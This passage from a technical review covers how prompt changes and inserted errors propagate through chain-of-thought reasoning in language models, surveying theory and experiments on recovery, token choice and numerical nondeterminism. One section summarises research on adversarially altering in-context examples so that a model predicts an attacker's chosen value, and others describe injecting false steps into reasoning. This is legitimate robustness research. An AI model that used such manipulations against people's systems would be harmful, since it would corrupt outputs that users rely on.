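In the stable case, the size of the final shift depends strongly on the direction of the edit. For large D, the smallest eigenvalue of S is (√α − 1)², so the worst possible edit produces a final shift of 1/(√α − 1) times its own length. A random edit typically produces a shift of only 1/√(α(α − 1)) times its length. These factors are 1 and 0.29 when α = 4, and 10 and about 2 when α = 1.21. Tests with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a chosen edit.

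### Experiments with softmax attention

Takanami and Pehlevan repeated the experiment with two less restricted models, one with linear attention and one with softmax attention. Both had a single layer with freely trainable matrices, and each task had 50 weights. The models trained on one-step predictions and then ran for 20 steps on new tasks, over a range of values for L and M.

Both models reproduced the broad pattern. With few training tasks, the error first fell and then rose. With many tasks, it levelled off when examples were scarce and kept falling when they were plentiful. The decline was more gradual with softmax attention than with linear attention. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that softmax limits the size of each update, since its weights must add up to 1.

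These experiments are evidence that the link between training data and useful chain length extends beyond the linear case. They all used exact labels, so they did not test whether softmax attention absorbs label errors in the same way.

### Skills that the training data lack

Too few tasks are only one cause of overthinking. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, show that it can also occur after unlimited training if the test inputs vary in directions that were rare in training. Their LSA layer learns to multiply each gradient by Γ⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix from the previous section. With many examples in the test prompt, a step multiplies the error in a given direction by roughly

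1 − (variance of the test inputs) / (value of Γ)

in that direction. Since Γ is small where the training inputs hardly varied, the layer takes large steps there. If the test variance is more than twice Γ, the steps overshoot by more than they correct.

In one experiment, the training inputs had ten directions with variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10. The test inputs had the same total variance, spread equally across the ten directions. The direction with the least training variance therefore had about 2.9 times as much variance in testing as in training. If the training prompts are long, Γ is close to the training covariance, and the formula gives a factor of about −1.9 per step for that direction. Longer chains did increase the error, both in LSA and in a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer.

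Longer training prompts made this worse, although they helped when training and test inputs matched. For LSA, at least, the reason is an extra term in Γ that shrinks as the training prompts get longer. This term keeps the steps small in rare directions, so short training prompts give some unintended protection.

Even when training and test inputs match, the best length depends on the task. Javanmard and colleagues measure a task's hardness by dividing the total variance of its inputs by the variance in their weakest direction. Inputs that vary equally in ten directions have a hardness of 10, and the skewed set above has a hardness of about 29. With 20 examples per training prompt, their bound on the squared error shrinks nearly eightfold per step for the equal inputs and less than threefold for the skewed set.

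They looked for a similar effect in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy to find greatest common divisors and another to find the roots of polynomials, then tested both on greatest common divisors.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning under 1,000 characters | Accuracy, 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Trained on divisors | 75.0% | 38.4% |
| Trained on polynomials | 29.0% | 20.8% |

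Javanmard and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning helps when the training data match the test and harms when they don't. The table fits their claim about harm, since training on polynomials lowered scores by 1.4 points in short answers and 6.4 in long ones. It fits the claim about benefit less well, because the advantage of training on divisors was about 45 points in short answers and only 11 in long ones. The models also chose their own lengths and probably wrote more on harder problems, so the comparison doesn't show how longer reasoning would affect the same problem.

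### Deliberately altered examples

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that an attacker can make a trained LSA layer predict any value for a new input by replacing a single example. The attacker can use an ordinary input and choose its label, or use any nonzero label and choose the input.

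The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so a large enough change to one label can move it to any value. The layer has no mechanism for detecting and excluding outliers. Ordinary least squares has the same weakness.

Anwar and colleagues study a single step, but the same attack works on the regression chain at every length because the estimate is always a weighted sum of the labels. Suppose a prompt contains ten copies of the example (1, 2) and η is 0.5. To raise the estimate by 10, an attacker has to add 200 to one label if the model takes one step, about 114 if it takes three, and 100 in the limit, so longer reasoning makes the attack slightly easier.

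Larger transformers are also vulnerable, but in a different way. Anwar and colleagues tested eight-layer GPT-2-style models on prompts with 40 examples and 20 weights. Changing one input brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacking through the labels usually meant changing several. Attacks designed for LSA made these models less accurate without producing the intended prediction. The larger models therefore don't seem to compute a single gradient step, so results for LSA may not apply to them in detail.

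Training on altered examples made models considerably more resistant to attack. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples could resist attacks that altered seven, in most cases with little loss of accuracy on normal prompts. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered examples stayed the same, but not when it grew in proportion to the prompt. Adding layers did not consistently help.

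### Weight vectors and sentences

Each step in the regression model is a weight vector rather than a sentence, and its exact values pass to the next step. A difference of 0.05 in one estimate therefore always affects the next, whereas a language model may choose the same words despite such a difference. The regression model also applies the same update at every step, so it can't reread a suspicious example, give it less weight or determine when to stop.

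A model with a fixed set of possible outputs behaves differently. *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a softmax attention layer whose prompt contains multi-step worked examples. At every step, the trained layer attends mostly to examples that match its current position, and the output is the allowed vector nearest to the result. The examples can be noisy, and some can contain wrong steps, as long as the correct next step is always the most common.

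With enough examples, every step of the answer is exactly right despite the noise. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the share that match the problem, so halving this share quadruples the number. In the regression model, by contrast, some effect of the noise remains for any finite number of examples, because no step rounds it away.

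## Errors that enter in the middle of the chain

A prompt change often affects the answer through one wrong intermediate step. In the problem about Herman's bird seed, a distracting sentence might lead a model to write "91 days" instead of the correct 90. In later steps, the model may repeat the error, enlarge it or correct it. Large reasoning models recover from nearly all the errors that researchers insert into their chains, although theories of error accumulation often predict that errors will grow. The models seem to recover mainly by going back to the prompt, which helps little when the prompt itself is misleading.

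### Independent errors and repair

Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of a wrong answer is then

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, this probability is about 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others. LeCun concluded from it that models that write one token at a time are doomed over long outputs.

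The formula has no way back from an error, but models often correct themselves partway through a text. We can add this by letting a chain that has gone wrong return to the right track with probability r at each step. If pₖ is the probability that the chain is wrong after k steps, then

pₖ = e + (1 − e − r)pₖ₋₁

and after n steps

pₙ = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

This equation has the same form as the bound on the hidden-state shift, and it reduces to the original formula when r = 0. With e = 1% and r = 10%, the probability of a wrong answer is 6.3% after 10 steps and levels off at 9.1% by step 100. A prompt change that doubles e to 2% raises the final level to 16.7%, so repair limits the effect of the change but doesn't remove it.

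Arbuzov and colleagues object to a different part of the formula, the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depended noticeably on distant context, and they give these key tokens a separate error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens. If 9 tokens out of 100 have an error rate of 1% and the rest 0.01%, the whole text is correct about 91% of the time, compared with 37% when every token has a rate of 1%. Arbuzov and colleagues haven't fitted this model to data, and the claim that k grows more slowly than n is a hypothesis.

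Errors are also not independent of each other. After a mistake on a key token, the text that follows tends to be consistent with the mistake, so it fluently continues a wrong idea. In the repair model, r may be lowest after the errors that matter most.

### All the paths from an error to the answer

These formulas count errors but ignore their size. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li and colleagues compare a chain that continues from the model's own steps with one that continues from the correct steps. Both chains have the same prompt, so the analysis covers what happens to an error once it is in the reasoning, but not the further effect of rereading a changed prompt.

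Each step can depend on every earlier step, so an error can reach the answer by many paths. Suppose step 1 contains an error and step 4 gives the answer. The error can reach step 4 directly, through step 2, through step 3, or through both. Each link between steps has a Jacobian, whose norm is the largest factor by which the link can multiply a small error. Li and colleagues multiply the norms along each path and add the products to get the amplification factor ρ for that error. If every norm is 0.5, the four paths contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, so ρ is 1.125.

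When all the norms equal a, the total factor for an error m steps before the end is a(1 + a)^(m−1). With a = 0.5, each link halves the error, but the total factor for an error ten steps before the end is about 19. If each step depended only on the one before it, there would be a single path and the factor would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

Errors are guaranteed to shrink if the norms of all the links into each step add up to less than 1. If the sum is at most s at every step, with s < 1, then no error has a factor above s, and the factors for all the errors add up to at most s/(1 − s). This condition is the counterpart of γ < 1 for a model that rereads its whole chain.

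Let uₜ be the largest error the model makes at step t when all earlier steps are correct. For a chain of T steps, Li and colleagues prove that continuing from its own steps increases the expected loss by at most

C₁(ρ₁u₁ + ρ₂u₂ + … + ρ_(T−1)u_(T−1)) + a curvature term

where C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The curvature term is there because a Jacobian describes only small changes. It depends on the errors in the chain that the model generates, so anyone who wants to calculate the full bound has to run the chain first.

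Zhang and colleagues find a similar danger in chains that break a problem into smaller questions. Suppose answering a question halves any difference between two versions of it, but forming the next question can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.2. The worst-case error in a long chain then grows by 20% per step, even though the product of the two factors is only 0.6, because a mistake can pass directly from one question to the next without going through an answer, where it would be halved.

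### Growth in small fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues tested their bound on models they had fine-tuned to carry out graph algorithms in text, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. The graphs had 10 nodes, and each reasoning step listed the nodes the algorithm had reached. In chains of one to six steps, the extra loss in Qwen-1.5B grew faster than linearly, and the bound grew roughly exponentially. Llama-1B and Gemma-2B behaved similarly.

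The bound was about 8 times the measured loss gap for Qwen-1.5B and between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times the gap for the other two models. A bound that loose can't be used to predict whether a particular chain will fail. That the bound and the gap both rise over six steps is weak evidence that they are related, since any two rising quantities would look related. A comparison of three training methods on Llama-1B and Gemma-2B provides better evidence, because the methods ranked in the same order by the bound as by the measured gap.

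The calculation also requires smooth outputs, so Li and colleagues replaced each predicted token with an average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. A model that writes text must choose a single token at each step, so the errors in its actual chain can be smaller or larger than those calculated with the average.

### Contraction near the answer

Errors have less effect in trained regression models. A new theorem by Li and colleagues extends the contraction result for linear regression to labels of the form y = (wᵀx)². They show that a layer with three attention heads can perform gradient descent on this problem, and that training can produce such a layer. Errors from earlier steps then shrink geometrically, as in the linear case.

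The theorem starts the chain from an estimate that already equals at least three quarters of the true weights. A simple case shows why the starting point matters. With one weight, a true value of 1, a single example x = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step replaces the estimate ŵ with

ŵ − 0.2ŵ(ŵ² − 1)

A step multiplies a small difference by about 0.71 near ŵ = 0.9 and by about 1.15 near ŵ = 0.3. The step can't be a contraction everywhere, because 1 and −1 fit the data equally well and a contraction has only one fixed point. An early error can therefore grow at first, then shrink toward zero once the estimate gets close to the answer.

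### Shorter chains and coarser weights

If amplification grows with the number of steps, leaving out steps should reduce it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on chains with randomly selected steps removed, which cut the total amplification factor by a factor of 92 for Dijkstra's algorithm and 181 for Prim's. However, the individual steps became harder and less accurate, so an intermediate number of steps gave the lowest loss.

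They combined this with quantization-aware training, which rounds the model's weights to a few allowed values during training. Li and colleagues argue that training the model to work despite the rounding favours solutions with smaller Jacobians. On the same two tasks, 1-bit weights reduced the amplification factor by a further 3.6 and 5.8 times.

The combined method reportedly improved accuracy by an average of 3.5% on seven tasks, five with graph algorithms and two with symbolic puzzles, and by 8.2% on inputs 10% longer than those in training. These seem to be relative gains. The method's published accuracy was on average 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative on each task, and 3.5 points higher on the longer inputs. Every method scored below 25% on graph inputs 20% longer than those in training.

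Ordinary training on complete chains helped on most of the tasks, but on depth-first search it gave an accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 71.4% for a model that gave only the answer. The combined method reached 74.4%. Extra steps can evidently lower accuracy in small models that write out an algorithm without checking it.

### Recovery in reasoning models

Larger models trained to reason at length do check their work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their own chains. They altered the text at that point in one of seven ways and had the model continue from there eight times. Two changes, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far, were harmless in content. Two others added noise, either random characters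 or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. Most models were robust on close to 100% of problems for nearly every type of change. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. All nine models had solved these problems before, so the results describe recovery on problems within a model's ability.

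von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into the same chain, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The table gives accuracy on logic problems for some of the models. The last column shows what five insertions would leave if each did as much damage as the first, independently of the others.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps | Five, if independent |
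|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99% |

The independent formula greatly overestimates the damage for the weaker models. Part of the reason may be that these models can solve some easy problems despite any number of inserted errors, but fail others after the first. For the stronger models the formula is about right, but each error does so little damage that the formula's accuracy hardly matters.

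Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued disturbed chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own. The smaller model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, compared with 65.3% for its own.

### Doubt and style

After an insertion, the models often wrote something like "Wait, that's not right". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed this kind of doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or a false statement and returned to normal within about five sentences.

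Expressing doubt helps models recover from some errors more than others. In a further test on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" right after each insertion. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the insertion was the start of unrelated reasoning at the 10% point. The gain was only about one point for wrong steps and false facts, perhaps because the models already caught most of them.

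The paraphrase did more consistent harm than the false statements. It lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%, and the models kept the more confident style as they continued. After an early paraphrase, several models also wrote chains about 60% shorter. A language model that compared the paraphrases with the originals judged 93% of the mathematics ones equivalent, so content lost in the rest may explain some of the harm. Still, a difference in style seems to persist along the chain, unlike a wrong number.

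Recovery also takes extra text. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ's chains 167% longer, and an inserted wrong step made them 16% longer. A long chain may therefore mean that the model was recovering from a disruption, which complicates any comparison of chain length with accuracy.

### Models that trust the text they continue

Models without this kind of training recover less often. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, changed a detail such as a decimal point or an operator, and let the models finish. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 89.3% after the change and 96.4% without it. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%. An early version of QwQ, another reasoning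 model, scored 66.4% when it continued its own opening but only 24.0% when it continued another model's. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ starts to check itself only when the text is in its usual style.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared five kinds of error by giving 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, with or without a fault, and having them complete the solutions. Each kind was tested on 100 problems. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, and changed units lowered it by 9. A false claim about what the problem's author thinks lowered it by 3 points, missing steps lowered it by 2, and unnecessary steps had almost no effect.

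| Model | Correct partial solution | With an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Increasing model size reduced the harm from arithmetic errors more than from any other fault. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the share of accuracy that a model kept rose by about 0.19 for arithmetic errors, 0.07 for changed units and 0.03 or less for the rest. These slopes are partly based on guessed model sizes, because companies don't publish the size of some of these models. The figure for units may also be unreliable, because many of the questions did not specify a unit, and a model that answered in seconds could be marked wrong even if its answer was equivalent to the one in hours.

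In one of their examples, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half of them away. The faulty solution gives the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halves it to get 27 instead of 28. Halving reduces the error from 2 to 1 but doesn't correct it. In another problem, the partial solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash goes back to the question, calls the number a typo and calculates 33, which removes the error. In practice, models often seem to recover by redoing the calculation rather than by gradually shrinking the error.

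### Altered results

A model can also reproduce an inserted error when it redoes the calculation. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the results of correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 but left the working intact. They then gave the text back to a model as its "previous thought", together with the question. In one case, R1 added two numbers as part of a long multiplication and wrote 159,973,389,714,262, which matched the altered result. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262.

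Cui, Hooi and colleagues scored each reply from 0.5, when the model resisted the altered digits, to 1, when it adopted them. On six word problems with one altered digit each, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, as it would if it had adopted the altered digit in two of the six problems, and o3-mini averaged 0.5. Telling R1 that its earlier reasoning was wrong lowered its average only to 0.83, but the average fell to 0.5 when they made its reply begin with a statement that the earlier reasoning was wrong. In separate arithmetic problems, models generally resisted better when more digits had been altered, perhaps because bigger discrepancies are easier to notice.

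The study used only six problems and does not compare models by size. Its results look very different from the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found, but here the altered text was in the prompt, presented as the model's own finished work, so the model started with a false answer. The experiment is closer to a test of a misleading prompt than to a test of an error in the middle of the reasoning.

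### Early and late errors

von Recum and colleagues found that early insertions did more harm than late ones. If every step shrank differences by the same factor, the opposite should happen, because an early error would have more steps in which to shrink. But the amount of correct reasoning before the insertion also matters. After 90% of a chain, the model has often worked out the answer already and can simply return to it, while after 10% it has little except the prompt to go back to.

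Other studies disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who did not test this themselves, cite one study in which early errors compounded and another in which errors near the end did disproportionate harm. The altered results in *Process or Result?* were also late errors, and they did a lot of damage because they replaced the conclusion. Position probably matters mainly because it affects how much correct material is still available to the model and how much reasoning remains in which to use it.

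### A chain that also reads the input

A small theoretical model shows how using the original input again reduces an error. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024), the prompt contains D worked examples. Each has an input with d entries, an intermediate result z (a weighted sum of those entries), and a final answer y (z plus random noise of variance σ²). For a new input, a linear attention layer first predicts z and then y. In a stepwise chain, the prediction of y uses only the intermediate results, while in an integrated chain it also uses the original inputs.

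When D is large, the integrated chain's prediction is approximately

(1 − w)z + wẑ, where w = (s − 2)/(s + 2) and s = (d − 1)σ²

Here ẑ is the layer's own intermediate result, which may be wrong, and z is the correct value, which the layer can recover from the input. In a stepwise chain, w is 1 and an error in ẑ passes through in full. With d = 11 and σ² = 1, w is 2/3, so an error of 0.3 in ẑ becomes 0.2 in the answer. Cui, He and colleagues state that w is always positive, but in their formula it is negative when s is below 2. The error then changes sign but still shrinks.

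Their formulas imply that the integrated chain lowers the expected squared error by 16/(D(s + 2)). With 100 examples and the same values of d and σ², the avoidable error falls by about 0.013, from 0.19. This small advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

They also conclude that the integrated chain is more sensitive to errors in intermediate steps than to errors in final answers. These are errors in the worked examples, not in the model's own reasoning, so this does not contradict their previous conclusion. By direct calculation, noise of variance 1 in the examples' intermediate results raises the squared error by about w²(d + 3 + σ²)/D, and the same noise in their final answers raises it by about (1 + (1 − w)²(d − 1))/D. (The published theorem omits the division by D in one term and treats the second effect as negligible.) With the values above, the increases are 6.7/D and 2.1/D,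 which agrees with their conclusion.

The conclusion fails for some values of d and σ², although they say it holds for all of them. If σ² is 0.2, then s is 2 and w is zero, so noise in the intermediate results has no effect to this order, while noise in the final answers adds 11/D. Integration doesn't create the sensitivity to noisy intermediate results. A stepwise chain has w = 1, so with σ² = 1 that noise would add 15/D, compared with 6.7/D for the integrated chain. The integrated chain is therefore better both at correcting its own step and at tolerating faulty steps in the examples.

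It has no such advantage when the new input itself changes. A change that moves z by 0.3 also moves ẑ by about 0.3, so the answer moves by the full 0.3 whatever the value of w.

### When the error shrinks

Inserted errors may make recovery look easier than it is, because they often clash with the text around them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tests rarely question a mistake in their own output but do question one in someone else's text. Adding "Wait" after the error led the models to correct it, so they had the ability but had not used it. Several reasoning models began their responses with such a word without being prompted.

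Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that strong models avoid shallow errors, so the errors they do make tend to be deep. If so, a high recovery rate from arithmetic slips is weak evidence that a model can recover from misunderstanding the problem.

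Errors in the reasoning therefore tend to shrink when the model is large or has learned to check itself, something in the prompt or the earlier text contradicts the error, and enough reasoning remains for the model to act on the contradiction. For example, a model that has miscounted the days of winter can count them again, but if the prompt says that February has 29 days, it will get 91 every time.

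Discarding the reasoning has the same limit, because the model still starts again from the same prompt. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li and colleagues monitor how widely a model spreads its attention and treat a wide spread as a sign of growing error. When the spread passes a threshold, the model summarizes its progress, drops the earlier steps and continues from the summary and the original question. This removes any error that the summary leaves out. With this method, the model succeeded on 76.4% of tasks in a long-context benchmark, about three times the rate of a competing method.

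## Token choice: why a tiny change can vanish or redirect the whole chain

The smooth bounds in earlier sections don't account for token choice. A model that writes out its reasoning chooses a token at every step, and a small prompt change either changes that token or leaves it the same. Most small changes leave a given token the same, so the text shows no trace of them. Occasionally one changes the token, and from then on the model continues from different text in the two chains.

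### Two candidate tokens

Suppose a model has calculated that Herman feeds the birds for 90 days. The two most likely next words are "Each" (as in "Each day he uses one cup") and "Every" (as in "Every morning he uses half a cup"). At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest logit, so only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose rewording the prompt moves this gap by 0.1 in favour of "Every".

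If "Each" was ahead by 1.0, it is still ahead by 0.9, and the model writes the same word. If "Each" was ahead by only 0.05, "Every" now leads by 0.05. The model writes "Every", and all later steps continue from a sentence that sets up the calculation differently. The rewording is equally large in both cases, so we can't predict from its size alone which will happen.

Even when the words are identical, the hidden states behind them still differ, so the rewording can shift the gap again at the next token.

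With sampling, it matters much less whether a change reverses which word leads. At temperature 1, with only these two candidates, "Each" has a probability of 73.1% when its lead is 1.0 and 71.1% when its lead is 0.9. If both runs use the same random number, they choose different words about 2% of the time, whereas at temperature zero they would always choose the same one. When the lead goes from 0.05 to −0.05, the sampled words differ about 2.5% of the time, compared with every time at temperature zero.

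### Written and latent chains under noise

Some models reason without choosing tokens. In a latent chain of thought, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input and writes text only for the answer. Comparing latent chains with written ones shows what token choice contributes. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) makes this comparison using GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and a latent method called COCONUT. Written chains were more accurate on GSM8K's arithmetic problems (42.9% versus 34.1%), but latent chains were more accurate on ProsQA (97.0% versus 77.5%), where the model has to search through linked statements such as "every worpus is a yimpus".

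One theorem concerns noise in the logits of a written chain. If the noise never changes which token has the highest logit, the final token is the same as without noise, with probability 1. The first token is unchanged, so the second step reads the same text and its token is unchanged too, and so on. This is close to restating the assumption, but it shows that noise doesn't accumulate from one step to the next. The result requires both runs to have the same prompt, because when the prompts differ, every step starts with a shift already in place.

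A latent chain has no such reset. For M steps, each with Lipschitz constant L and fresh noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates, Zou and colleagues give the expected squared error as

dσ²(1 − L^(2M))/(1 − L²)

They print this as an equality, but their proof establishes only an upper bound on the error. After six steps, the factor multiplying dσ² is 1.33 for L = 0.5, 6 for L = 1 and 18 for L = 1.2. The formula behaves like the smooth bound on the hidden-state shift, so a latent chain whose steps are contractions stops accumulating error after a few steps.

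Zou and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength and measured accuracy. The written chains kept their accuracy at low noise levels, then lost it sharply. The latent chains lost accuracy from the smallest noise levels, and declined faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

Accuracy can drop sharply even without a strict threshold. If the gap between two tokens is Δ and the noise in that gap has standard deviation s, the right token still scores higher with probability Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zou and colleagues derive an accuracy curve of the same form.

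| Noise in the gap, s | Token survives, gap 1.0 | Token survives, gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 54.0% |

With a gap of 1.0, the decline seems to start only when the noise is about half as large as the gap. With a gap of 0.1, it starts at one-tenth of that noise level. The two kinds of chain may therefore differ more in the scale of the curve than in its shape.

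The test also favoured the written chains. In those chains, the noise entered just before the output layer, where it could flip a token but could not reach the vectors that later tokens attend to. In the latent chains, the noisy state itself became the next input.

Zou and colleagues' argument is weaker when they attribute the fragility of latent chains to small gaps. They prove that if the top token has probability p, its lead over the runner-up is at least ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 and 0.4 for p = 0.6. In the GSM8K problem they plot, the latent model's top probability was between 0.2 and 0.5. At those values the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't show that the gaps were small. For example, a token with a probability of 40% and sixty rivals at 1% each leads by ln 40, or 3.7.

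### Sudden jumps in a reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues disturbed the start of the chain, where a prompt change would occur. They added a random vector with a fixed norm between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings and ran the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero. This change is smaller than any typed edit, because even a typo replaces whole token embeddings.

In about 90% of pairs, the disturbed and undisturbed runs began with the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance between the runs' hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when a token first differed, then soon levelled off, because hidden states stay within a bounded region, which limits how far apart two unrelated passages can be. The transition looked smoother when Jaca and colleagues compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of single hidden states.

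They also calculated the Jacobian of each part of the network. Both attention and the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, could enlarge a difference at every layer. For a change in a random direction, the mean square of the factor by which the feed-forward layers multiplied the change was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Normalization worked against this growth, as described earlier.

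The paper's abstract lists residual connections as a second restraint, but the analysis in the body supports the view that they mainly help a difference persist. A residual connection adds the layer's output to a copy of the incoming vector, including any difference it carries. If the layer multiplies that difference by −0.5, the sum contains half the original difference, and if it multiplies it by 0.5, the sum contains one and a half times the original.

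Jaca and colleagues also tested how the difference travels from the prompt to a later token. They limited attention to a window of recent tokens and counted how many tokens the two runs wrote before they split. With a one-token window, nothing could pass along the text, and the runs never split. With slightly larger windows, they split almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again never split, because they filled the window with identical text before any token differed, and the altered prompt was no longer in the window. With large windows, the model could always attend to the prompt, and the runs split, but later.

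Token choice erases a disturbance completely only in the intermediate case, because the text and everything the model can still read have become identical with and without the disturbance. In a standard reasoning model, the prompt stays in the context, so the disturbance can still affect the choice of each new token.

### What the growth exponent measures

Physicists describe sensitivity to small changes with a Lyapunov exponent, λ, the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If λ is positive, the distance between them grows exponentially, like e^(λt), which is a defining feature of chaos. Three recent papers use the term for language models, but each calculates something other than this rate.

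Farid defines the exponent as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the product of the Jacobians of K successive steps can stretch a vector, divided by K. If three steps can stretch a difference eightfold, the exponent is (ln 8)/3 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to doubling at each step. This definition applies to infinitely small differences, and Farid's November 2026 review lists the exponent's value along generated text as unmeasured.

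A few months earlier, Jaca and colleagues fitted e^(λt) to the measured distance between two actual runs. They found a negative λ while the tokens agreed and a positive λ around the first different token. The exponential generally fitted poorly, and they report no reliable overall value for λ. They prefer to count the tokens before the runs first differ.

The two papers are compatible. Farid's table marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured and cites Jaca and colleagues. This is right, because seeing two runs separate doesn't require a growth rate. The Jacobian definition is also awkward to apply at temperature zero. An infinitely small change can't flip a token unless candidates are exactly tied, so the derivative of the chosen token is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it doesn't exist. Farid cites work by Jones that avoids this problem by feeding back the average embedding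 of all candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Positive exponents occur in that smooth system, but models write by choosing one token at a time.

The third version comes from Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026). *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* studies six-step latent chains on GSM8K and takes the logarithm of the ratio of each move's length to the previous move's length. This value was negative throughout for a method called CODI and had a sharp positive peak in the middle for COCONUT, so the paper calls CODI a stable attractor and COCONUT an expanding system. But the ratio follows only a single run, so a chain that always moves by the same distance scores zero even if its distance from a neighbouring chain doubles at every step.

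Duraipandian and colleagues also tested this directly by adding noise to the input embeddings of versions of both models with extra training. Relative to its length, the hidden state shifted more in COCONUT at all three noise levels, but they point out that COCONUT's hidden states are shorter, which inflates a relative measure. At the two lower noise levels, chains that ended in a wrong answer shifted more than those that ended in a right one.

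Whether the growth is exponential determines how much a smaller perturbation delays the split. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, making the perturbation ten times smaller delays the split by ln 10/0.1, or about 23 tokens. If the perturbation instead stays the same size and flips any token whose gap is small enough, making it ten times smaller makes the average wait ten times longer, provided small gaps are evenly spread. For example, if a shift of 0.001 flips 1% of tokens, the first flip comes after about 100 tokens on average, while a shift of 0.0001 flips 0.1% of them, so the first flip comes after about 1,000. In either case, the size of the original perturbation no longer matters once a token has flipped.

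### Rounding error as the smallest change

Two runs of the same prompt can produce different chains. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, tested how far such errors change the output of reasoning models.

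*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changing order of additions to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how busy the server is.

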